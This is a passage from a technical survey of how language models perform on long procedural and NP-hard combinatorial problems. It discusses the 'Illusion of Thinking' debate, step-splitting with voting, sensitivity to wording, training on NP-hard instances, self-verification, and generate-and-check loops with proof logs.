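- River Crossing: ferry n actors and their n agents across a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is there.
- Blocks World: rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without reasoning, and DeepSeek R1 with the ordinary model V3. They took 25 samples for each puzzle size, allowed up to 64,000 tokens, and checked every move with a simulator. On the easiest puzzles, the ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and both kinds scored zero on the hardest ones.

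The reasoning models began to write less as the puzzles neared the size at which their accuracy collapsed, although they had plenty of tokens left. The effect was strongest in o3-mini. Even when the models were given an explicit algorithm for Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping, they failed at about the same puzzle size as before.

A constant error rate per move can explain a sudden collapse in Tower of Hanoi. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so it roughly squares the chance of success. A model that succeeds 90% of the time would drop to 81% with one more disk, then to 66%, 43%, 19% and 3%. In a later version of *The Illusion of Thinking*, R1 solved 18.2% of its attempts with eight disks and collapsed at nine, where squaring 18.2% gives about 3%.

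Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, criticise the original study for omitting this baseline. They calculate that a model with 99.99% accuracy per move would complete the 8,191 moves for 13 disks only 44% of the time. Small error rates do compound in this way, but the same model would solve eight disks 97% of the time, and the tested models were already failing at that size. In failed attempts with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40.

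Other results do not fit a constant error rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect on the 31 moves of the five-disk Tower of Hanoi but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves. It made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve. Accumulated error also does not explain why the models wrote less on harder puzzles, a pattern that Yang and colleagues also saw in NPPC.

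### Which objections survive

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objects that the models ran out of tokens. Lawsen estimates that each move takes ten tokens, so a limit of 64,000 tokens allows 12 or 13 disks. Lawsen concedes that most models collapsed before nine disks, and suggests that they cut their answers short before reaching the limit. Some models did write that they were shortening the list of moves, but that does not explain a wrong move near the start of the list.

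Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested this objection in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time and started each new prompt from the position it had reached. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies of the model working in dialogue did worse. They struggled from four disks onwards and often moved disks back and forth without breaking a rule. The objection therefore holds only for the largest puzzles, and Shojaee and colleagues removed those with more than 12 disks.

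A second objection, that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution, is correct. With a boat for three people, the puzzle is impossible for six or more pairs, yet the original study scored the models' answers to those puzzles as failures. The researchers later limited the puzzle to fewer than six pairs. Their conclusion about the puzzle partly stands, because the models had mostly failed at three pairs, which is solvable.

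The third objection is that models can solve these puzzles by writing code. Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, and reports very high accuracy, though from only a few trials. In tests by Khan and colleagues, o4-mini sometimes called solvable River Crossing puzzles impossible when it worked in text, but solved them when it used code. These results show that the models knew or could find a suitable method, which fits the finding that supplying the algorithm did not help. They do not refute the failures measured when models worked only in text.

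### Following a procedure and searching

Tower of Hanoi has a known rule that determines every move, so a model that follows the rule never has to compare alternatives. The puzzle tests whether a model can carry out a procedure over many steps. Backtracking search also requires the model to choose between options and recover from dead ends.

In Dellibarda Varela and colleagues' River Crossing tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved the puzzle for 100 pairs with a boat for four, which takes up to 200 moves. A simple procedure works here: two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and the cycle repeats. With a boat for three, the model used the most tokens and failed most often on just four or five pairs. The simple cycle doesn't work in these cases, and few other sequences of moves do. The number of steps was therefore a poor guide to difficulty when the model had to find the steps itself.

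An error rate per step is also harder to define for a search. In the six-vertex example, colouring vertex 3 green led to a dead end but was not an error, whereas wrongly ruling out blue would be one. Results from Tower of Hanoi or running totals give some indication of how often a model makes such bookkeeping errors, but little indication of how many steps it will need.

### Splitting the task and voting on each step

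If errors accumulate because one long text contains the whole computation, splitting up the computation should help. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that does this to an extreme degree. It solved Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake.

Each call to the language model covers one move. The prompt gives the current position but not the earlier history, and the model returns the move and the resulting position, which goes into the next prompt. *LEAD* (2026) uses the same arrangement, which it calls "atomic decomposition", on Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, and points out that it removes errors that build up in the context.

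Splitting cannot be enough by itself, because a million calls with 99% accuracy would still almost certainly include thousands of mistakes. MAKER therefore samples several answers for each move and continues until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. It also discards responses with warning signs such as a faulty format, since these often contain other mistakes. If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, it wins with probability

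p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

For p = 0.99, a lead of three votes reduces the error rate to about one in a million, which gives a 34% chance of completing all the moves. A lead of four raises that chance to 99%. Each vote added to the required lead makes an error about 99 times less likely, so reliability improves much faster than the cost grows. Meyerson and colleagues found that relatively small models without reasoning were good enough.

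This is strong evidence against any fixed limit on the number of steps that a system of language models can carry out. However, it depends on the researchers having defined the steps in advance, on the right answer to each step being more likely than any wrong one, and on the votes not all sharing the same mistake. The system also differs from a model working alone in one long text, because a program passes the position from one call to the next.

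In September 2026, Xu and colleagues tried a looser form of splitting with GTA, an agent for solving graph problems in text. GTA first uses a component trained to choose a format for the graph. On one task about connections in sparse graphs, accuracy ranged from 60.5% to 89.1% across four formats. GTA then plans an algorithm and breaks it into smaller steps for an unmodified language model to carry out.

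With Phi-4 as that model, GTA raised accuracy by 15.6 points, to 69.1%, on the easy half of GT Bench and by 8.5 points, to 41.5%, on the hard half. On the easy half, planning and splitting accounted for 7.0 points of the gain, and selecting the format accounted for most of the rest. The system still got more than half of the hard problems wrong, so it is far from exact. Much of GT Bench also consists of problems with fast algorithms, so the overall scores are weak evidence of how well the system handles search.

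### Applying these methods to backtracking

MAKER can in principle run a backtracking search. For graph colouring, each prompt would have to contain the graph, the colours assigned so far and the colours already ruled out at each vertex. If the order of vertices and colours is fixed, every step has one right answer, so voting can guard against errors. The record of assigned and ruled-out colours grows only with the number of vertices, not with the length of the search.

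Voting does not help the model choose a promising branch. In the six-vertex example, every correct vote at step 3 would be for green, because green is the first legal colour for vertex 3, and the search would still reach a dead end. If the vote is instead on which colour will lead to a solution, the most likely answer may be wrong, and adding more votes will then make the wrong choice more certain. Voting on complete answers can also fail, because the six-vertex graph has six valid colourings and correct answers can split the vote. It makes more sense to test each complete answer with an outside checker.

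Some errors do less damage in a search than they would in Tower of Hanoi. Suppose that, at step 7, the model wrongly rules out blue for vertex 3. The search then goes back to vertex 4, colours it blue, and finds a valid colouring with vertex 3 green. The formula (1 − e)^m therefore underestimates the chance of success when a problem has many solutions. If there is only one solution, a model that wrongly closes the branch containing it will report that none exists. A proof that no colouring exists allows no such errors, because the model must close every branch correctly.

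The main obstacle is the number of language model calls required. The worst-case bound for three-colouring a graph with 60 vertices is about 27 million steps, about 26 times MAKER's roughly one million steps, and every step would need several calls.

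## Recalling familiar patterns versus carrying out an algorithm

A model can get a computation wrong by misreading edges or accumulating errors. It may also skip some of the computation and write something that resembles the solutions in its training data. Graph colouring, knapsack and the travelling-salesman problem appear in many textbooks and web pages, so a model has many solutions to imitate.

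An *algorithm*, in the sense that matters here, is a procedure whose result depends only on the instance. A colouring program gives the same answer whether the vertices stand for exams or party guests. *Recall* means producing an answer from its resemblance to training examples, so the result also depends on the wording and on how familiar the problem is. Write s(I) for a prompt that describes instance I in style s. If a model M reads every prompt correctly and carries out an algorithm, then

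P(M solves s(I)) = P(M solves t(I))

for any two styles s and t. This suggests a test: change the style, keep the instance, and see whether accuracy moves.

A change in accuracy after rewording does not prove that the model relied on recall, because the new wording may be harder to read. A model whose accuracy stays the same may still be following a poor algorithm, such as the greedy rule, which can use one more colour than necessary on the six-vertex graph whatever the vertices are called.

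### Everyday stories and inverted rules

Duchnowski, Pavlick and Koller (2025), in *A Knapsack by Any Other Name*, ran this test on graph colouring, knapsack and the travelling-salesman problem. They generated 150 random instances of each problem, with 4 to 9 vertices for graph colouring, 4 to 9 cities for the travelling salesman and 4 to 24 items for knapsack. Because the instances are random, a model is unlikely to have memorised the answers, though it may have memorised methods.

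Each instance is presented in textbook wording and as three everyday stories. In one colouring story, a teacher wants to divide students into as few groups as possible without putting friends together. A travelling-salesman story is about seating United Nations representatives around a table with as little political tension between neighbours as possible.

Every wording also has an inverted version with the opposite rule. Inverted colouring requires different colours for vertices that are *not* neighbours. The researchers also swapped edges and non-edges, so the correct colourings stay the same. For the six-vertex graph, the inverted prompt would list the six pairs that have no edge in the original, such as 1-3 and 4-5.

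In the inverted travelling-salesman problem, the goal is to find the longest tour. Each distance d becomes m − d + s, where m is the longest distance and s is a random shift. A tour of n cities has n legs, so a tour of length D becomes one of length n(m + s) − D, and the shortest original tour becomes the longest. In the inverted knapsack problem, the goal is to find the least valuable set of items whose total weight is above a minimum. The solution is the set of items left out of the original knapsack.

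The table shows the percentage of instances that four models solved optimally in text alone, for textbook, story and inverted textbook wording. GPT-4o and Llama received a worked example with a chain of thought, while the two reasoning models received no example.

| Problem | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B | DeepSeek R1 | Qwen3-32B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | 60 / 55 / 1 | 52 / 32 / 0 | 100 / 97 / 38 | 77 / 78 / 35 |
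| Knapsack | 50 / 48 / 45 | 37 / 33 / 11 | 63 / 62 / 67 | 29 / 27 / 28 |
| Travelling salesman | 37 / 28 / 28 | 25 / 17 / 10 | 35 / 23 / 28 | 15 / 14 / 17 |

Across three problems and three styles of text-only prompt, three models without reasoning were less accurate on stories in 26 of 27 comparisons, by about six points on average. The reasoning models' accuracy hardly changed, except that R1 lost 12 points on the travelling-salesman problem. That loss may be due more to the length of R1's responses than to recall, because in 93 of 100 failed text-only responses that the researchers read, R1 had reached its token limit before settling on an answer.

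Inversion lowered accuracy far more, but mainly on colouring. In an inverted colouring prompt, the constraints are the pairs that the prompt leaves out, so the model has to work out the missing pairs before it can start. The other two inverted problems don't have this extra step, and R1's accuracy rose by five points on one and fell by seven on the other. Much of the drop on colouring may therefore come from the extra work rather than from unfamiliarity. However, the extra step does not explain why Llama also lost 26 points on inverted knapsack.

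The simplest explanation based on recall is that models solve the familiar problem instead of the one in the prompt. Duchnowski and colleagues tested this by checking whether wrong answers to inverted problems would have been optimal under the textbook rules. Only 10% of GPT-4o's wrong answers would have been. The gap usually remained even when the prompt named the underlying textbook problem. R1 named that problem unprompted in about 70% of its responses, and on inverted problems it often added that the problem it had been given was different.

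Failure to recognise the problem also seems to explain little of models' unreliability when they write code. In *FrontierOR* (2026), the average share of feasible answers across five models fell from 48.7% to 46.4% when the models received the mathematical formulation of 50 optimisation tasks as well as the description in words.

There is better evidence that models without reasoning rely on a familiar *method*. Duchnowski and colleagues built a second set of problems that a greedy rule does not solve optimally. With the same style of prompt, GPT-4o's accuracy on textbook wording fell from 60% to 25% on colouring and from 50% to 15% on knapsack. The accuracy of R1, a reasoning model, fell less, from 100% to 98% on colouring and from 63% to 49% on knapsack. The harder colouring set has no graphs with fewer than six vertices, which accounts for some of GPT-4o's drop.

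On the harder knapsack set, GPT-4o did better with stories (24%) and with the inverted rule (39%) than with textbook wording (15%). One possible reason is that textbook wording prompts the standard greedy rule, which takes the items with the most value per unit of weight. The researchers chose these instances because that rule fails on them.

### Why story wording sometimes matters little

Describing GraphGym's tasks as practical situations instead of in graph terms barely lowered the models' average accuracy. This is compatible with the larger effect on Duchnowski and colleagues' problems, because many of GraphGym's tasks combine several exercises. Even in graph terms, these tasks are not famous textbook problems, so a model has less to recall in either wording.

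An average over models can also hide a strong effect on some of them. Xu and colleagues compared each model's accuracy in its best and worst graph formats. The gap was 2.0 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 7.3 for GPT-4o-mini, 9.2 for QwQ-32B, 2.8 for o3-mini and 1.9 for DeepSeek R1. Mid-strength models were the most sensitive to format, since the weakest model failed in every format and the strongest handled them all. The effect of story wording may follow the same pattern.

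Accuracy also depends on how the story states the constraints. In Duchnowski and colleagues' stories, each relationship has its own short sentence, such as a statement that students 1 and 3 are friends. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) compares this approach with free narrative for 2-SAT. Accuracy was similar across several fixed templates, but about 25 points lower when a language model rewrote the clauses as a story. Detective stories were the hardest, followed by spy and heist stories. The paper attributes most of the drop to the difficulty of extracting the clauses, which makes the drop more a reading problem than a failure of recall.

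A story can also make a problem easier. *StoryCoder* (2026) improved the code of 11 models by retelling programming problems as structured narratives, apparently because the narratives brought scattered constraints together. By contrast, in *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (2026), Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues had a model rewrite problems specifically to make other models fail, and accuracy at writing programs fell by 20 to 30 points. Whether rewriting a problem helps or hurts, and by how much, therefore depends on who does it and why.

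Everyday wording alone does not much hinder recent models, since the best of them found the optimal solution to about nine in ten of the small problems that Jiang and colleagues' NLCO presents as stories.

Some surface changes have much larger effects than a story does. *Teaching LLMs to See Graphs* (2026) reports that a language model's accuracy on the same graphs ranged from 37.3% to 94.0% depending only on the order of the vertices in the prompt. GTLM, which is designed to use the graph's structure as well as its text, made the same prediction in 11,997 of 12,000 comparisons. It nearly meets the definition of an algorithm above, at least for changes of order. *Large Language Model for Discrete Optimization Problems* (2026) reports that rearranging the input text considerably improved results on some assignment and warehouse-location problems.

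### Two studies from before reasoning models

The suspicion that models recall instead of computing comes largely from two earlier studies. *Faith and Fate* (2023), by Nouha Dziri and colleagues, tested models on multi-digit multiplication, logic grid puzzles and finding the largest sum of numbers from a list without taking two neighbours. The researchers represented each calculation as a graph of intermediate results, so they could measure its size and see where a model went wrong.

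GPT-4 and other models of the time became much less accurate as the calculations got larger. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on many examples made it almost perfect at the sizes it had trained on, but it failed on larger ones. Correct answers were also more common when parts of the calculation had appeared in the training data. Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models were matching fragments of familiar calculations instead of learning a general procedure.

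*Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (2024), by Kaya Stechly, Karthik Valmeekam and Subbarao Kambhampati, tested whether language models can learn a procedure from worked examples. They gave GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus examples of how to rearrange stacks of blocks, ranging from general advice to instructions for one narrow type of problem. The examples helped substantially only when they closely matched the problem, and the benefit faded as stacks grew taller than those in the examples. A procedure for stacking blocks works at any height, so the models seem to have imitated the examples rather than followed a procedure. However, errors also accumulate over the longer solutions that taller stacks require, which could explain part of the decline.

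Reasoning models have weakened the case that models can only match fragments. They can follow a procedure for hundreds or thousands of steps, as the running-total experiments showed, and R1 found an optimal colouring for every random graph in Duchnowski and colleagues' textbook set. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) points out that in May 2026 a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics. No complete solution can have been in its training data. The model may still have combined familiar techniques in a new way, and a system that can do this can also lose track of a long colouring search.

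### What training on NP-hard problems teaches

If models rely on familiar patterns, training them on millions of fresh instances might teach them a general method instead. Li, Fang and colleagues tried this on a smaller scale in *NP-Engine* (2025). They built instance generators for ten NP-hard problems and trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, on about 5,000 instances by reinforcement learning. For each problem, a program checks whether an answer is feasible, and a heuristic supplies a good answer for comparison.

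The model receives 1 point for a properly formatted response and loses 1 for a badly formatted one. It also loses 1.5 points if the answer is infeasible, or gains between 0 and 1 if it is feasible, depending on the ratio between the answer's value and the heuristic's. Most of the reward comes from feasibility. In the travelling-salesman problem, a properly formatted but infeasible tour scores −0.5, a feasible tour three times as long as the heuristic's scores 1.33, and one that matches the heuristic scores 2.

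The results follow the same pattern. In the table, quality is the average ratio to the heuristic's answer, as a percentage, and infeasible answers count as zero.

| Type of problem | Feasible, before → after training | Quality, before → after | Quality, OpenAI o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colouring, clique, independent set | 11.0 → 89.7 | 3.1 → 27.8 | 86.4 |
| Meeting scheduling | 40.0 → 85.0 | 19.8 → 43.5 | 94.5 |
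| Balanced graph partition | 67.0 → 99.0 | 34.0 → 53.8 | 51.4 |
| Subset sum, set cover, knapsack | 26.7 → 93.7 | 15.2 → 79.1 | 87.3 |
| Travelling salesman, Hamiltonian cycle | 3.5 → 98.2 | 1.0 → 28.9 | 65.1 |
| All ten | 29.6 → 93.1 | 14.6 → 46.6 | 76.9 |

The trained model gave feasible answers slightly more often than o3 (93.1% against 91.5%), but its answers were much worse. In a separate experiment on the travelling-salesman problem alone, the best training recipe made every tour feasible and raised quality from 1.9 to 29.0. A score of 29.0 means the tours were still more than three times as long as the heuristic's. For 50 cities placed at random in a square, visiting them in random order would score about 22, and always going to the nearest unvisited city would score about 80. NP-Engine's cities may be distributed differently, but the model seems to have learnt to list every city once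 while learning very little about keeping the tour short.

Results on the subset problems are more encouraging. The set cover test instances had 30 to 40 elements to cover, compared with at most 30 in training, and the subset sum instances had 15 to 20 numbers, compared with at most 15. A quality score of 79 on these larger instances suggests that the model learnt methods that work somewhat beyond the training sizes, although a good average score does not mean that the answers were exact.

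Li and colleagues also tested the model on five benchmarks in logic, mathematics, science and instruction following, and its average score rose from 50.4 to 53.6. Instruction following improved most, by 6.1 points, while the two mathematics benchmarks improved by about 2 points. None of the benchmarks tests a new NP-hard problem, so these results do not show whether learning ten such problems helps the model solve others.

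Another approach is to train on written-out solutions. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *GraphThought*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B until it rivalled o1-mini on GraphArena. Some of the training texts record the steps of a heuristic. For harder problems, a solver first finds a good answer, and a program then writes a text that builds it one element at a time.

A text of the second kind omits the search. For example, the largest independent set in the six-vertex graph is {2, 4, 5}. The text might add these vertices in order without explaining why starting with vertex 1 would lead to a smaller set. From many such texts, a model can learn which vertices tend to belong to good answers. This heuristic is useful, but the texts contain no dead ends from which the model could learn to backtrack.

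Training models on graph problems has had mixed success in teaching them skills that transfer. *Surface Cues Over Structure* (2026) describes earlier results from the NLGift benchmark, in which models trained this way coped with some changes in meaning and numbers but struggled with realistic problems. Part of the difficulty may be in reading the problem. *VLM Fine-Tuning for End-to-End Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) reports that a model trained on both pictures and text outperformed a text-only version and generalised better to larger instances.

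Newer training methods change what is rewarded. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth Solutions can Improve LLMs* (2026) ranks a model's answers to the same problem against each other, so a better tour gets a higher reward even when the optimum is unknown. *GRAIN* (2026) makes the test of changing a problem's surface part of training by rewarding a model when its answer stays the same under new names and narratives.

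### Recalled methods and learnt algorithms

Recall and computation can happen together. Someone who remembers the greedy rule and applies it to a new graph is doing both, and so is a programmer who writes backtracking from memory. If GPT-4o follows greedy strategies, as its results on the harder instances suggest, then it does carry out an algorithm, and it is unreliable because that algorithm is inexact.

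People are also sensitive to wording. *Language Models Can Resolve Reference Compositionally, But It's Not Their Native Strength* (2026) compares people and language models on a task about relationships between people. Replacing ordinary English with abstract symbols lowered human accuracy from 85.0% to 74.0% and the models' average from 95.1% to 79.7%. A joint analysis found no significant difference between the two groups in the size of this effect. The task is not a graph problem, but the result shows that people who understand a task can still do worse when its wording changes. A six-point drop on everyday stories is therefore poor evidence that a model cannot reason. The drop is still a practical problem for anyone who needs exact answers, since wording does not affect a classical solver once it has the correct instance.

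In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024), Abulhair Saparov and colleagues trained small transformers to find paths in graphs and then traced how the networks reached their answers. With suitable training data, the networks learnt a recognisable algorithm. For each vertex, they computed the set of vertices reachable from it, and each layer enlarged these sets by merging them. But the task became harder to learn as the graphs grew, and adding parameters did not solve the problem. The experiment shows that a transformer can learn a graph algorithm from examples. Because these networks only searched graphs, it does not show whether a general-purpose chatbot uses such an algorithm when it colours a graph.

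## Checking an answer, and proving that no better one exists

A model that sometimes misreads an edge or loses track of a search could still be reliable if a check caught each mistake before anyone used the answer. The work needed for that check depends on the claim, and differs greatly between "this colouring is valid", "no colouring uses fewer colours" and "no three-colouring exists".

### Feasible, optimal, impossible

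Checking that an answer is feasible is the easy part. To check a colouring of the six-vertex graph, a program compares the colours at the two ends of each of the nine edges. *BeyondBench* (2025), a benchmark for language models, includes a procedure of this kind that is only a few lines long and runs in time proportional to the size of the graph.

The same procedure also has a line that checks optimality by comparing the number of colours used with the smallest possible number, which must already be known. In the six-vertex graph, the triangle 0-1-2 needs three colours, which proves that a valid three-colouring is optimal.

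Calling a solution optimal always includes the claim that no better one exists. With the extra edge 4-5, ten comparisons are enough to confirm that a colouring with four colours is valid, but they don't show whether three would do. The earlier argument about the odd ring around vertex 0 proves that no three-colouring exists, so four colours are optimal.

A clique or an odd ring is enough to explain the "no" for these two graphs in a sentence. But many graphs without a three-colouring contain no such obstacle, and no known type of certificate is short for all of them. If one existed, every problem in NP would have short certificates for "no" answers as well as "yes" answers, which most complexity theorists doubt.

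### GPT-4 as its own checker

Checking a colouring is much easier than finding one, so it seems natural to let a model review its own answers. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) tested this on GPT-4 in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*. They generated 100 small planar graphs (graphs that can be drawn without crossing edges) and told the model the smallest number of colours each one needed, so any valid colouring within that limit was optimal.

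GPT-4 checked five proposed colourings for each graph: a correct one, one in which exactly one edge joined two vertices of the same colour, a valid one with too many colours, a random one, and one that GPT-4 had written. Of the 500 proposals, 118 were correct, and GPT-4 rejected 113 of those. It accepted 25 of the 382 incorrect ones. Its overall accuracy was 72.4%, below the 76.4% it would have scored by rejecting everything.

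The reasons GPT-4 gave were often false. When it reviewed the 100 correct colourings, it invented an edge in 72 cases and misstated a vertex's colour in 29. Typically it picked two vertices of the same colour and claimed that they were neighbours. Later reasoning models sometimes invented edges too, but this usually led them to wrongly answer that no valid colouring existed.

The researchers then put the checker into a loop. GPT-4 proposed an answer, the checker tested it, and GPT-4 tried again if the answer failed, for up to 15 rounds. They ran the loop on graph colouring, block-stacking plans, and the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. The table gives the percentage of 100 problems solved.

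| Method | Colouring | Block stacking | Game of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, no check | 16 | 40 | 5 |
| GPT-4 checks its own answers | 2 | 55 | 3 |
| Most common of 15 answers | 14 | 42 | 6 |
| Outside checker, reports only pass or fail | 38 | 60 | 36 |
| Outside checker, names the first error | 37 | 87 | 38 |
| 15 fresh attempts, outside checker | 40 | 68 | 28 |
| 25 fresh attempts, outside checker | 44 | 72 | 42 |

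The error rates explain most of the collapse on colouring. If GPT-4 is right 16% of the time and wrongly rejects 96% of its correct answers, it proposes and accepts a correct colouring in only 0.7% of rounds and a wrong one in 5.5%. Only about 11% of accepted answers are therefore correct, compared with 16% without checking. In block stacking, GPT-4 wrongly rejected only 15% of correct plans and self-checking raised its score, which supports this explanation.

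*Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (2025) derives how long such loops run. If a proposal is right with probability μ, and the checker wrongly accepts with probability e₊ and wrongly rejects with probability e₋, the expected number of proposals per accepted step is

1 / ((1 − μ)e₊ + μ(1 − e₋)).

GPT-4's colouring rates give about 16 rounds, so many of its loops would reach the 15-round limit without accepting anything. The paper concludes that rejecting a correct answer is the worse error when computing time is limited. But for anyone who needs an exact answer, accepting an incorrect one is worse, because the loop then ends with a wrong answer that appears to have passed a check.

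Stechly and colleagues also conclude that the content of the feedback hardly matters, since fresh attempts did about as well as attempts guided by a list of errors. This holds for colouring but not for block stacking, where naming the first error raised the score from 60% to 87%, far above the result for 25 fresh attempts. The steps of a plan run in order, so the first faulty one shows where to resume, whereas repairing one clash in a colouring can easily create another.

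### Later models

GPT-4 was not a reasoning model, and its basic prompt did not ask it to go through the edges before giving a verdict. Reasoning models check much of their work unprompted, and Heyman and Zylberberg saw them correct some of the edges they had invented. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models judged the individual steps of their own solutions to open-ended mathematics problems. Each judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. This is a modest standard, because a model that approved every step would make the two shares equal. GPT-4's colouring verdicts, however, did no better than rejecting every colouring would have done.

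Training also helps. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that small models became much more accurate at checking their own solutions after being trained to do so, and that the improvement carried over to checking another model's solutions. Weak self-checking is therefore partly due to a lack of training.

Recognizing that no solution exists remains harder. Verma (2026), in *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard*, asked three models without long reasoning to say only whether a formula was satisfiable. Llama 4 Maverick was right about all 60 random satisfiable formulas and wrong about all 60 random unsatisfiable ones, the same score a model would get by always answering "satisfiable".

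Llama 3.3 seemed to do better on pigeonhole formulas, which encode the impossible task of putting n + 1 pigeons into n holes with no sharing. It labeled all five standard versions unsatisfiable. After Verma renamed the variables and shuffled the clauses, its accuracy fell to 7%, although neither change affects the problem or its shortest proof. The model's correct answers in this test were therefore not evidence that it had a proof.

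Asking for the evidence itself is more informative. The evidence is an assignment if the answer is "satisfiable" and a proof if it is "unsatisfiable". Zhang, Chen and Chen found that the models best at telling their paired formulas apart also tended to give assignments that worked. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) tested 24 models on writing proofs that a program could check. One set of 300 problems included 70 graphs, typically with ten vertices or fewer, for which the model had to prove that no three-colouring exists.

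Each line of a proof had to follow from at most five earlier lines, and a SAT solver checked every step. The researchers added the limit of five after OpenAI models submitted one-line proofs that derived the conclusion from all the premises at once. Such a proof is logically valid, but the SAT solver has to do the whole search.

The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, proved 72% of the 300 statements, GPT-5.2 proved 53% and o3 proved 22%. Small slips in notation did not count against them. The leading models did well on the colouring problems, but models outside the top eight scored below 50% on them. Simple backtracking solves a colouring problem on a ten-vertex graph almost instantly. Still, progress has been fast, as GPT-4o proved only 1% of the full set.

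Arkoudas and Batzoglou also found that models often wrote a faulty step and then rejected the same step when given it on its own. This suggests that having a model check its steps one at a time would catch more errors than asking it whether the whole answer is right. Even then, the model would be checking the steps with the same weaknesses it had when writing them, which an edge-comparing program does not have.

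### Generate and check

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), by Stechly's co-authors Kambhampati and Valmeekam with others, had already proposed a design in which a language model generates a complete solution and outside critics test it. If any critic finds a fault, a program turns the criticism into a new prompt and the process repeats. The critics can be programs or human experts, and the model may also help fill in an incomplete description of the problem.

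If the critics are correct and cover every constraint, every answer the loop returns is feasible, however often the model is wrong, but the loop may return none. *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (2024) points out that the system is complete only if the model can generate every relevant candidate. Backtracking has a stronger guarantee, because it tries or rules out every colouring.

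The appeal of such loops is clear from a short calculation. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and the checker is perfect, then

P(at least one success in k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

For p = 0.2 and k = 10, the chance that at least one attempt is correct is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Fourteen attempts bring it above 95%. A model that is wrong four times in five can therefore be part of a fairly reliable system.

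A checker can also test a solution before it is complete. If a model picks a suitable colour 95% of the time, it has less than a 5% chance of colouring 60 vertices without a mistake, so testing only complete colourings wastes most of its work. In *CORE* (2026), the checker tests each partial solution and reports which earlier choices conflict with the new one. When every colour fails at a vertex, the search procedure combines those reports, much as a clause-learning solver does when it reaches a conflict.

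With Qwen2.5-7B as the proposer, *CORE* solved 73% of 200 block problems, compared with 41% for a single chain of thought and 55% when the model revised its own answer. The paper's colouring experiments used a simulated proposer that ranked a known correct colour first 30% of the time. They therefore test the search procedure rather than a language model's ability to colour graphs.

### Where repeated attempts stop helping

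GPT-4's colouring results show that assuming independent attempts can be far too optimistic. If each attempt independently had a 16% chance of success, 15 attempts would be expected to solve 93% of the graphs and 25 to solve 99%, but GPT-4 solved only 40% and 44%.

Part of the reason is that 16% is an average. If GPT-4 could always colour 16 of the graphs and never the other 84, its average would also be 16%, and extra attempts would add nothing. Its actual chances vary from graph to graph, but less sharply than that. Attempts on the same graph also tend to repeat the same mistake. For example, a model that invents an edge between the two highest-numbered vertices may do so every time, and a checker that rejects those answers does not improve the next one.

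The chance of success also shrinks as problems grow. When p is small, the number of attempts needed is roughly proportional to 1/p. Suppose a model has a 20% chance at 20 vertices and that this halves with every five vertices added. At 60 vertices the chance is 0.08%, and matching the 89% success rate takes about 2,900 attempts instead of ten. The number of attempts then grows exponentially with the number of vertices, as the running time of search does.

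In optimisation, a checker can pick the better of two feasible tours by comparing their lengths, but it cannot establish that no better tour exists. When Jiang and colleagues kept the best of up to eight answers on NLCO, results improved at first and then levelled off, while the computation required kept rising in proportion to the number of samples. The weaker models did not catch up with the stronger ones at any number of samples.

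A flat curve could mean that the model has found the optimum or that it keeps missing it, and we can't tell which from the samples alone. A lower bound limits how far the best answer found can be from the optimum. If the best tour so far is 500 km long and a separate calculation proves that every tour is at least 490 km, the best tour so far is at most about 2% too long. Stechly and colleagues avoided this problem by supplying the smallest number of colours in advance, but most people planning a real timetable don't know that number.

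If the problem has no solution, the loop never succeeds. On the ten-edge graph, every proposed three-colouring fails the check, but a thousand failures do not prove that the next attempt will fail.

### Proof logs

Classical solvers can certify that a problem has no solution. While a SAT solver runs, it can record each clause it learns in a *proof log*. A separate program can then check the log, so the result doesn't depend on the solver being correct. A common format is DRAT, which *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (2016) defines as a sequence of added and deleted clauses. An added clause must never turn a satisfiable formula into an unsatisfiable one. The log ends with the empty clause, which no assignment can satisfy, so the original formula had no solution.

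Ten added clauses are enough to prove that the ten-edge graph has no three-colouring. The first is "vertex 0 is not red or vertex 4 is not green". To check it, the program makes vertex 0 red and vertex 4 green, then fills in whatever is forced: vertex 1 must be blue, vertex 2 green and vertex 3 blue, which leaves no colour for vertex 5. The second clause, checked in the same way, rules out a red vertex 0 with a blue vertex 4. Vertex 4 also cannot be red when vertex 0 is red, so the third clause is "vertex 0 is not red". Three similar clauses exclude green for vertex 0, and three more exclude blue. Vertex 0 then has no colour left, so the tenth clause is the empty clause.

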